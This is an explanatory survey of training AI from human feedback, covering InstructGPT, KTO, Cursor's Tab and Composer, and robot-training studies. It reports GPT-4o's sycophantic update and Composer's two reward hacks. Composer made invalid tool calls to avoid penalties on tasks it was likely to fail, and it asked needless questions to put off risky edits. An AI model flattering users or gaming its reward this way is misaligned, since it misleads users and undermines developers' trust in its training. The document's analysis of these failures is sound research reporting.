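A live trainer generally wants the behaviour they are teaching, whereas InstructGPT's labellers judged answers to other people's requests. They followed rules that OpenAI had written and often had to guess what the customer wanted. They agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. If every pair of answers had one correct order and labellers made independent mistakes, each label would be right about 84 per cent of the time and carry roughly 0.36 bits of information about that order. But some of the disagreement must reflect differences in taste, so some pairs have no single correct order.

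The timing also affects what a trainer can notice. Someone training a robot sees it get worse and can change tactics or stop, but a labeller ranking a batch of answers does not see how the rankings affect the model. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of both the reward and the drift penalty. The labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so with the sign reversed, the model learned to write it in response to any opening, even an innocent one. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to halt training.

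Collecting labels in batches also has advantages. Ziegler and colleagues first collected labels continuously as the model trained, but found it hard to catch careless labellers before their answers affected the reward model. They also tried asking for scores from 1 to 10, but the labellers' standards drifted as the model improved. The same had happened with the people who rated the COACH researchers' virtual dogs.

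### What pretraining contributes

InstructGPT needed thousands of times as many judgements as Fido, but it learned a much larger range of tasks. It could learn them because of *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict text that people wrote for other purposes.

Continuations in the storytelling tasks were 24 tokens long. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of that length, nearly all of them gibberish. A learner starting from nothing would be like Turing's child, who had to discover a poem by guessing. A labeller shown four random strings could not say which was happiest. The pretrained model already puts most of its probability on readable sentences, so the labeller only has to indicate which of those are better. Five thousand choices among four options carry at most 10,000 bits, which was enough to change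 the model's style but far too little to teach it English.

The drift penalty makes this division of labour explicit. Ziegler and colleagues note that, if training were perfect, the final probability of a text would be proportional to

ρ × e^(score / β)

When β is 0.1, scoring 0.23 higher than another text multiplies a text's odds relative to the other by ten. Human feedback therefore reweights what the original model might have written. A good answer that the original model would almost never produce needs a very high score to become common.

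Pretraining also helps the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues built theirs from the language model, so it did not have to learn what words mean from the labels. Deep TAMER's image compressor helped in a similar way on a small scale, because it learned to describe the screen before the trainer gave any feedback.

Training still took a lot of computing overall. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion calculations a second for a day. Ouyang and colleagues used 60 for the reinforcement learning stage of their largest model. Models could learn from fewer human judgements because most of the learning had moved to pretraining, which needed no new ones. Robots in 2017 had no store of recorded movements comparable to the text used in pretraining.

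### One score for a whole answer

InstructGPT's training treats each prompt as a separate task. The model answers, the reward model scores the whole answer, and the task ends. Researchers call this a *bandit* problem because each choice has a single payoff and no later consequences, like a pull on a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit".

Within an answer, the algorithm still takes later rewards into account. Stiennon and colleagues treated each token as a step and used a discount factor of 1, so the first token could receive as much credit for a good summary as the last. But if we count the whole answer as one action, as the labeller does, the learner is myopic in the same way as TAMER, because it is trained to maximize the score for the current answer without regard to the rest of the conversation.

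With one score per answer, the model cannot accumulate reward sentence by sentence, so it avoids the loops that Knox and Stone's simulated cars got stuck in. Padding can still raise the score if the reward model scores longer text higher, as the one for summaries did.

The disadvantage appears in longer conversations. Suppose a user asks a vague question, and the model can either guess or ask what the user means. Asking might lead to a much better answer on the next turn, but the model receives no reward for that turn. It will learn to ask only if labellers rank the clarifying question highly because they expect it to lead to a better answer. TAMER's designers also relied on trainers to consider an action's later effects.

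### Preferences as judgements of decisions

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a group that included TAMER's inventors, argued that the usual comparison formula misdescribes what people are judging. The formula assumes that people add up the reward inside each clip. The researchers proposed that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, a quantity called *regret*.

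Suppose a robot is six steps from an exit and gets a reward of −1 for every step, so its best possible total is −6. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the exit, and another shows it taking two steps away.

| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best possible reward afterwards | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the exit | −2 | −4 | −6 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −8 | −10 | 4 |

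Both clips contain the same reward, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. If people judge by regret, the formula uses 0 and −4 as the totals and predicts a 98 per cent chance that they choose the first clip, as most people surely would.

If people do judge by regret, the "reward model" learns the *optimal advantage* of each action, meaning how much worse that action is than the best one available, rather than its reward. In this example it would learn to give 0 to each step towards the exit and −2 to each step away. The robot can then take the action with the highest number without planning ahead. The discount factor makes no difference, because the best future total is always 0.

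COACH also treated feedback as an advantage, but measured it against the learner's current behaviour. Optimal advantage instead compares an action with the best one available, so its value for that action stays the same throughout training.

This gives a reason why developers ignored later turns in a conversation when they trained language models. Knox and colleagues call that an "unexplained decision" if the reward model's output is an ordinary reward, which a learner should add up over time. If the output is an optimal advantage, choosing the answer with the highest score is correct. The program is the same under both interpretations.

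The interpretation would matter to anyone who used such a model to train over whole conversations. If the errors in a learned advantage make the values around some loop add up to more than zero, a learner that sums them without discounting will circle forever. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the learner will try to finish even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared summing the values with acting on them directly in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. Performance differed in 75 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted the better method in 73 of them.

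Those runs used simulated preferences that followed the regret rule, so they show only what happens if people judge this way. The researchers rely on their own earlier study for evidence that people do. In that study, regret fitted a set of human preferences better than summed reward. The researchers did not experiment on language models.

The experiments of Christiano and colleagues suggest that how people compare clips depends partly on their instructions. The contractors were told to consider only what they saw in the clip, which encourages people to add up outcomes. Yet in Enduro they gave credit for getting closer to a car the player had not yet passed, as the regret rule would predict.

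### Were the robot trainers ancestors of InstructGPT?

Researchers originally developed RLHF for simple simulated robots and Atari games, according to Ouyang and colleagues, who cite Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper. Paul Christiano worked on all four projects from the backflip to InstructGPT, and Jan Leike worked on the first and last.

The link to people who trained robots with live rewards is much weaker. Christiano and colleagues cited TAMER and COACH, but not Fido, and described the two algorithms as "less similar" to their own. They acknowledged that TAMER also learned a reward function, but said it did so in much simpler settings. They objected that COACH learns only while a person is giving feedback, which would be impossible in a game that takes thousands of hours to master.

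"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" follows the basic approach of Riad Akrour and colleagues, whose 2012 and 2014 papers covered learning from comparisons of whole runs. Its way of asking people to compare short clips follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. The formula it uses to predict people's choices from scores comes from a method for ranking things by comparing them in pairs, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

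Other parts of the language-model method came from outside robotics. Ziegler and colleagues took the drift penalty from Natasha Jaques and colleagues' work on generating sequences and dialogue. Stiennon and colleagues traced their reward modelling to research on ranking search results. Neither paper cites Knox's work on TAMER or MacGlashan's on COACH, and the InstructGPT paper doesn't either.

The citation evidence fits parallel development better than direct descent, although ideas can spread without being cited. TAMER used a learned model of human approval eight years before the backflip, but the researchers who applied reward models to language built on different work. The two lines of research met in 2023, when Knox and Stone turned to the training of ChatGPT.

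## Language models trained on users' approval and rejection, 2024 to 2026

InstructGPT learned from about 40 contractors, who ranked several answers to each prompt. Users of a finished product normally see only one answer and react to it with, for example, a thumbs-up, an ignored suggestion or an irritated reply. These reactions resemble a robot trainer's button presses more than a contractor's rankings. Products with millions of users collect huge numbers of them, and between 2024 and 2026 they became an important source of training data for language models.

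### KTO and answers marked good or bad

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without building a reward model, by making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. *KTO*, published by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues in 2024, needs neither a reward model nor pairs, only answers that somebody has marked as desirable or undesirable.

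KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. KTO applies this idea to the change in an answer's probability during training:

r = ln(π / ρ)

This is the ratio used in the drift penalty, with π for the model in training and ρ for the original. Training then tries to increase the value of each marked answer:

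value of a good answer = σ(β(r − z))

value of a bad answer = σ(β(z − r))

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly it levels off. The reference point z estimates how far the model has drifted overall from the original. If the model makes a good answer more likely through a crude change that affects everything it writes, z also rises and the value barely improves, so the model has to learn what is specifically good about the answer.

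KTO also reacts differently to mistaken labels. Suppose β is 0.1 and someone accidentally marks a bad answer as good after training has made that answer much less likely, with r − z at −50. In a 500-token answer, this means each token's probability has fallen by about 10 per cent. The table shows each method's correction as a share of its largest possible correction. For DPO, the gap is the difference in r between the preferred answer and the other one.

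| Gap | What the model has learned so far | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | The opposite of the label | 3% | 99% |
| 0 | Nothing either way | 100% | 50% |
| +50 | What the label says | 3% | 1% |

DPO changes a model most when a label contradicts what the model has learned so far, while KTO barely changes it. KTO's approach helps when the user pressed the wrong button. But KTO treats a correct label on a difficult example the same way, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail to learn from such examples.

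The researchers compared KTO with DPO on models with roughly 1 to 30 billion adjustable numbers, mostly using GPT-4 to judge the answers. KTO matched or beat DPO at every size. For one model, replacing DPO with KTO raised the score on a school mathematics test from 40.0 to 53.5 per cent, though scores on general knowledge and programming tests hardly changed. KTO also beat DPO after the researchers threw away 90 per cent of the good examples and gave the remaining ones more weight, which matters for a product whose users mostly complain.

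The researchers made most of these labels from comparisons, marking the preferred answer in each pair as good and the other as bad, although both might have been good. In a test closer to real use, they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72 per cent. This model won 63 per cent of comparisons with reference answers, against 60 per cent for DPO on the full data. The margin of error was nearly four points either way, so the test shows that single verdicts can do about as well as comparisons, but not that they do better.

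An even simpler method matched DPO on every model except the largest. The researchers gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, as a robot trainer with two buttons would, and used a standard reinforcement learning formula.

### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o rollback

The KTO experiments used fixed collections of labels. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and added users' ratings to the training rewards. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of giving honest or sensible advice. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

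OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

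An extra reward signal can change which answer scores higher without being wrong most of the time. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the two scores are simply added, the flattering answer gets 1.6 and the frank one 1.4.

| Weight on users' thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
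|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.70 | Frank |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.74 | Frank |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.78 | Flattering |

The switch happens at 37.5 per cent. Any other change that weakened the main reward would bring the model closer to that point. OpenAI did not publish a test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

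More feedback would not have solved the problem, because users' liking for flattery is a consistent bias, not a random error. Users also rated one answer at a time, and someone who enjoys being agreed with may not find out until later that the advice was bad. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

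OpenAI's checks had a similar weakness. Before release, the company tried the model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other things, so a model that has learned to attract thumbs-up votes tends to do well in them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm this, and it released the update because of the users' reactions.

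### Cursor Tab and the 25 per cent threshold

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, gets feedback from users who aren't trying to teach it anything. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer either presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. The model runs on every keystroke and cursor movement, more than 400 million times a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

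A wrong suggestion is distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had used a separate filter that estimated a suggestion's chances from 11 features and hid it if the score was below 15 per cent. Cursor's researchers instead put the decision into the reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

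0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when p is above 25 per cent. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of being accepted is worth 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 10 per cent chance is worth −0.15, so the model should show nothing. The same method works for any threshold t, with rewards of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. The model never has to report a probability, because the threshold follows from maximising the reward. Cursor's actual reward also took account of a suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

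By choosing 25 per cent, Cursor's researchers judged for all their users that one accepted suggestion makes up for the interruption of three rejected ones.

The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 25 per cent of them, the change would look like this:

| | Old model | New model |
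|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Share accepted | 25% | 32% |
| Accepted | 250 | 253 |
| Rejected | 750 | 537 |

With 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and were interrupted less often. These figures do not show whether the accepted code was any better, since a programmer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later.

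### Why Tab needs fresh data

Tab learns by a *policy gradient* method, which makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward they earned. COACH, the algorithm for training a robot with praise and punishment, used an update of the same form. The calculation assumes *on-policy* data, meaning suggestions made by the current version of the model, so suggestions from an older version can push the model in the wrong direction.

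Suppose the model can make one of two suggestions, A or B. Users accept A 60 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time, so under the simplified reward A averages 0.35 and B averages 0.05. An earlier version of the model chose A 10 per cent of the time, but the current version chooses A and B equally often.

| Source of 100 suggestions | Total reward for A | Total reward for B | The update favours |
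|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 50 × 0.35 = 17.5 | 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 | A |
| Earlier version | 10 × 0.35 = 3.5 | 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 | B |

With the old data, B gets the stronger push only because it appeared more often. A programmer could correct for this by multiplying each reward by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, which is 5 for A and 0.56 for B. This restores the totals in the first row. But if the old version chose an action once in a thousand times and the new version chooses it half the time, its reward would be multiplied by 500, so one accidental keypress could dominate an update. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay on training language models by reward, notes that the correction is exact in theory but causes extreme variance in practice.

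Cursor's solution was to release new versions quickly. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to send a version to users and collect the data for the next step. At 400 million requests a day, the model handles 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

In October 2025 the developers of RLinf, an open-source training system, tried to reproduce the method. In their version of an editor, a suggestion counts as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so an interruption could be recorded as a rejection. But the developers did not have enough users to train on, so they had another language model score the suggestions. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that a small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, slightly above that of a model about twenty times its size. A language model also marked the final test, so the result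 shows that the training software works but is only weak evidence of what programmers would accept.

### Composer and its two reward hacks

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and converts the users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, runs automatic tests to catch any serious decline, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

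The researchers gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5 and compared the results. With the updated version, edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. The gains were modest, and the researchers published no baseline rates or margins of error. Still, an edit that stays in the code is a better sign of usefulness than a single keypress, because the programmer has had time to find out whether the code works.

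Composer also learned two ways of avoiding bad rewards. One involved tool calls, the commands by which the model reads a file or runs a program. The researchers had been discarding any example with an invalid call, so these calls never received a negative reward. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and Composer has a 20 per cent chance of completing a task. A real attempt is worth −0.6 on average, while an invalid call is worth 0. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

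This could happen even though the model learned nothing directly from the discarded examples. Punishing failed attempts makes them less likely, and since the probabilities of all the model's options must add up to one, the alternatives, including broken calls, become more likely. The researchers fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then be worth −1, and an honest attempt would again be the better choice.

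The other hack was harder to spot because asking users clarifying questions is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Nothing in the reward eventually made editing the better option, and Composer's rate of editing began to fall steeply. The researchers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

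Tab's reward is also 0 for doing nothing, but there this works as intended, because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. A needless question from Composer wastes the user's time, and the reward didn't account for that. InstructGPT's training didn't take later turns into account, so it risked the opposite bias, toward asking too few questions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users than in a simulation, but also easier to detect, because people trying to get work done will complain. They say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward accurately reflects what users want. This argument fits Composer's hacks well, since users don't want broken commands. It fits GPT-4o less well, because many users liked its flattering answers and rewarded them rather than complaining.

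### Truell and the link to Fido

Michael Truell, who built Fido with Joshua Gruenstein in high school, co-founded Cursor and was its chief executive when both systems were developed. According to *Cursor’s 25-year-old CEO is a former Google intern* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Truell went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and spent a summer at Google working on language models for ranking items in a feed. In 2022 he and three classmates started work on an AI assistant for mechanical engineers. About six months later they turned to programming, which they had at first avoided because they thought the field was too competitive.

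SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November. Truell is now senior vice president of AI software at SpaceX's AI division, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026).

Fido and Tab both learn from a person's immediate reaction to what the machine has just done, but their methods differ. Fido estimated the value of each action and trained repeatedly on stored experiences, which helped it learn from as few as 6 to 18 signals. Tab adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly and depends on fresh data, which is practical because it has millions of signals. The connection between the projects is biographical, through Truell, and there is no evidence that Cursor's methods came from Fido. Neither of Cursor's posts on Tab and Composer mentions Fido or names Truell as an author.

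*Echo* (2026), which studies how AI systems can learn from the way users refine their work, also cites the older robot research, specifically Knox and Stone's first paper on TAMER.

### How much one reward can teach

Turing argued in 1950 that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment can receive no more information than those signals carry. In 2025, companies were using reinforcement learning to train language models on long problems in mathematics and programming, with a program checking whether the final result was right. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same argument to this training, comparing the information in its rewards with the information in pretraining.

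In pretraining, the model receives the correct next token after every guess. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, each correct token can convey about 16 bits of information at first, and about 3 bits later, when the model can predict most of the text. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, or a million on a long programming task, before it receives a single "right" or "wrong". The table adds a row for Tab, assuming a suggestion of 20 tokens and an acceptance rate of 25 per cent.

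| Training | Tokens per signal | Most information per signal | Most information per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 1 | about 3 bits | 30,000 bits |
| Accepted or rejected code suggestion | 20 | 0.81 bits | about 400 bits |
| Long reasoning problem | 10,000 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Long programming task | 1,000,000 | 1 bit | 0.01 bits |

A verdict carries a full bit of information only if success and failure are equally likely. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, each verdict carries 0.011 bits on average, because failure is expected, so it takes almost 90 attempts to convey one bit. This is one reason reinforcement learning needs a model that can already do the task some of the time.

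*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tested the basic claim in 60 small training runs, in which a model had to memorise a random number. As the theory predicts, the model learned far faster when shown the number than when told whether its guess was right. But a random number is the worst case for learning from rewards, because nothing the model already knows can help it guess.

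Ord did not rule out that reinforcement learning could work. These figures are upper limits, a program can give partial credit, and some information is more useful than the rest. Whether an answer was right always matters to the task, but the exact wording of a hasty website comment rarely does. Ord guessed that training with so little information would produce models that are very good at the tasks they practise but improve less at everything else.

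*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (July 2026) addresses why reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten updates, which is almost impossible with pretraining. It also addresses why training the model to imitate its own successful attempts usually works less well, even though imitation provides a signal for every token.

According to the essay, this is because nearly all the bits in pretraining are unrelated to the task. To imitate a successful attempt, a model must learn to predict every word in it, including many that didn't affect the result. A reward for success carries at most one bit, but that bit is about exactly what the trainer wants. A strong pretrained model needs only a small change in the right direction, so a few such bits can be enough.

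The essay and Ord agree on the arithmetic, and that practice on a narrow set of tasks mainly improves performance on those tasks. They disagree about how much the low bit count matters for a model that has already learned a great deal. The success of ten-step training favours the essay's view, although its author calls the explanation speculative.

The explanation also suggests why Fido could reuse old experiences but Tab cannot. A learner that starts with almost no training gains more from the extra data than it loses from that data being slightly misleading. A language model has already had so much training that most wrong updates make it worse.

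The essay assumes that the reward perfectly specifies the goal, which is roughly true when a program checks the answer to a calculation, but less so for user feedback. A thumbs-up may mean that the answer was correct, that it was pleasant, or that the user was in a good mood. Some of the information in that one bit is then about something other than the goal, and a reward that can change a model in ten updates can make it sycophantic just as quickly.

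### Users' verdicts and automatic checks

Cursor still trains models like Composer mainly in simulated programming environments, and adds rewards from live feedback. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two earlier stages: further pretraining to improve the model's knowledge of code, then large-scale reinforcement learning on realistic programming problems. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush adds that the company began with Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, and that better pretraining improved the results of reinforcement learning.

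The main reason Jackson and colleagues give for using live feedback is that a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite accurately, but not the programmer. The simulated stage can teach the model to write working code, while users' reactions show whether the code is what they wanted.

Another advantage of simulated problems is that the model can attempt each one many times. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares the rewards of several attempts at the same problem. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the model learns from what set those two apart. A user normally sees only one attempt, and a rejection doesn't show whether the model did badly or the request was impossible. For this reason, RLinf's developers had to give up GRPO when training on live feedback and use a method with more random variation in its updates.

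In November 2026, Tan, Li and colleagues proposed a method in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* for improving small assistants while they do everyday work for a user, who cannot be expected to judge the same task repeatedly. Training only on the attempt that the user judged left better approaches undiscovered. Their method saves a copy of the task as it stood at the start and makes further attempts on the copy. The model scores these attempts itself, using the user's verdict on the original attempt as a fixed reference.

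The extra attempts help only if the model scores them accurately enough. If it judges an attempt correctly 70 per cent of the time, each score provides about 0.12 bits of information, so seven extra attempts could add at most about 0.8 bits to the user's verdict. This assumes that the model's mistakes are independent, but a model that misunderstands what the user wants will probably misjudge all seven attempts in the same way. Tan and colleagues analyse theoretically when the benefit of more attempts outweighs such errors.

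Users can also say what was wrong, which conveys far more than approval or rejection. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) treats the two kinds of feedback separately. The reward for a whole conversation depends on whether the customer bought something, and training on purchases improved the assistant's recommendations. A remark such as "that's too expensive" shows how a particular reply should have changed, and the program converts it into corrections to individual tokens. Training on these remarks made the assistant better at handling customers' objections. The two kinds of feedback were complementary, and training on both, in either order, worked much better than asking the untrained model to review its own answers.

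*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses written comments to improve the reward model. The reward model is itself a language model, so the researchers can add the comments to its instructions without retraining it. They tested this on short-story writing, using a language model in the role of the expert whose comments guided the training. During training, they collected a few new judgements from this expert to check whether the stories were still improving by its standards.

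## Robots taught by human feedback, 2018 to 2026

A robot usually learns on one machine, only as fast as it can move, with one person watching, while a language-model company can collect feedback from millions of users at once. In 2013 one person's feedback was enough for an expert to teach the robot Nexi a few simple behaviours with two buttons, but folding laundry or plugging in a memory card involves far more choices. The robots that later learned such tasks most reliably had a person who took over the controls when they went wrong. Otherwise, that person judged only whether the whole attempt had succeeded, so the robots got little praise or scolding for single actions.

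Live scoring of single actions also continued, mainly in simulation. It supplies most of the evidence about untrained people.

### Live scores from fifty untrained people

In *GUIDE* (2024), Zhang, Ji and colleagues recruited 50 adults to train programs to play three simulated games from images: bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and catching an opponent that runs away. The trainers knew nothing about the tasks or the algorithm. Each gave a continuous score between −1 and 1 by moving a mouse over a window instead of pressing buttons. The training method used the same estimated reaction delay for everyone, two seconds in bowling and one second in the other games.

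GUIDE adds these scores to the game's own reward and uses a discount factor of 0.99, which had led most of Knox and Stone's simulated cars to drive in loops. The treasure game partly protects against this by deducting one point per step. Full praise only cancels that deduction, so a loop can earn at most zero, while the treasure is worth 10.

Each trainer gave feedback for ten minutes, and then a reward model that imitated the trainer's scores supplied the feedback for another ten. In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than that of the same learner without a trainer. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE also beat an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. That comparison favoured GUIDE, because Deep TAMER learned only from the trainers' scores, while GUIDE also received the game's reward. In bowling, all the methods did about equally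 well.

The 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests trained better programs than the group as a whole. In the chasing game, people with faster reflexes got better results, probably because their scores were applied to the right actions.

A year later Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed the same people's scores and found that trainers had scored nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. They suspected that people praised any exploration at first and later expected the program to head for its target. An invented example shows the damage this does:

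| Time | Behaviour | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Wanders around the maze | +0.5 |
| Early | Stands still | +0.1 |
| Late | Heads for the treasure | +0.6 |
| Late | Wanders around the maze | −0.5 |

A model fitted to these scores gives wandering an average of 0, which ranks it below standing still, although the trainer never preferred standing still. If the program compares only scores from the same period, it correctly ranks heading for the treasure first, wandering second and standing still last.

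Pref-GUIDE makes such comparisons within windows of about five seconds, treats small differences as ties, and fits a reward model with the comparison formula used for language models. It beat GUIDE in all three games with the 15 best trainers, but with all 50 it did slightly worse than GUIDE at finding treasure, because some people's scores were too erratic to help.

Ji and Chen then had the 50 reward models vote on which of two clips was better, and trained a new model on the votes. This version did best with both groups of trainers. In the maze games it also beat a reward that experts had designed from distances and explored area. But it used 500 minutes of feedback per maze game, and someone teaching a robot at home does not have fifty trainers. Neither study had its trainers teach a physical robot.

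### Reactions people give without meaning to

Scoring a machine continuously is tiring, but people often frown at a clumsy robot without being asked. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how much a machine could learn from such reactions. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care, but nobody told them to teach it or to react.

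Six of the researchers then watched the recordings next to a disguised version of the game and tried to rank the three kinds of object by value. On average they put about 60 per cent of the pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50. Only one of the six did significantly better than chance, with about 78 per cent. The faces contained usable information, but most of the researchers could not read it reliably. A smile can mean satisfaction, amusement or frustration, and it may come before the event as well as after it.

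Cui and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict reward from facial movements. The network could rank events from recorded reactions and improve the taxi's policy from live ones. They then used it to rank recordings of a robot arm sorting cans, a test they describe as a proof of concept. At the researchers' average accuracy, a learner would need many more reactions than deliberate signals, although reacting takes the viewer no effort.

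Two studies from 2025 took feedback from brain signals instead of facial expressions. When a person notices a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can detect a signal called an error-related potential. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, a program converted brain signals into rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to move objects past obstacles. The arm learned about as well as with a detailed hand-written reward, and much better than with a reward only for finishing the task. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* applied the same idea to a seven-jointed arm and varied how heavily the brain signals counted. The program that decoded the signals in that study first had to be trained on brain recordings, and the method also requires a person to wear electrodes.

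### Comparisons after practice on other tasks

Asking people to compare two clips avoids relying on a standard that drifts, but early comparison methods for robot tasks needed far too many answers, in some cases up to 50,000 to teach a simulated arm one household task. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, reduced the number by pretraining the reward model.

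The researchers trained the model on comparisons from ten earlier tasks to find a starting point that a few updates could adapt to any one of them. Opening a window and opening a door both involve reaching for a handle, so a model that has learned one needs less feedback to learn the other. For a new task, the program adapts the model to the first batch of comparisons. After each later batch, it returns to the starting point and adapts the model again using all the comparisons so far.

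On six new tasks, the simulated arm needed a twentieth as many comparisons as before and succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time on almost all of them. A program that knew the correct reward made the comparisons. A twentieth of 50,000 comparisons is still 2,500, which would take a person about four hours at one answer every six seconds. Hejna and Sadigh considered about a hundred answers a reasonable number to ask of a person.

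They then tested the method with human users on four simpler simulated tasks. To ask fewer questions, the method chose pairs of clips on which its reward models disagreed most. Such pairs are informative in theory, but they often looked identical to people, a problem that doesn't arise when a program gives perfect answers. The researchers added a "skip" button and more randomly chosen pairs. With these changes, people could teach the arm to close a window, which they could not do with an earlier method that had no practice tasks. The practice was less useful for closing a door, because the arm could succeed by slamming into it, while the pretrained model favoured taking hold of the handle.

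On a physical arm, policies learned in simulation brought the hand to within about 6 centimetres of a target on average, compared with 10 to 13 for the earlier method. This was a basic reaching task, so the results are little evidence of whether comparisons can teach a robot useful work.

### Taking over the controls

The evidence on corrections comes from researchers and skilled operators training their own robots. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system called HIL-SERL that trains one task at a time:

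1. An operator steers the robot for about five minutes to collect examples of success and failure. These train a small classifier that recognises success, usually with more than 95 per cent accuracy, and supplies the reward.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises by reinforcement learning. The operator watches, takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or is heading for trouble, and then hands back control.

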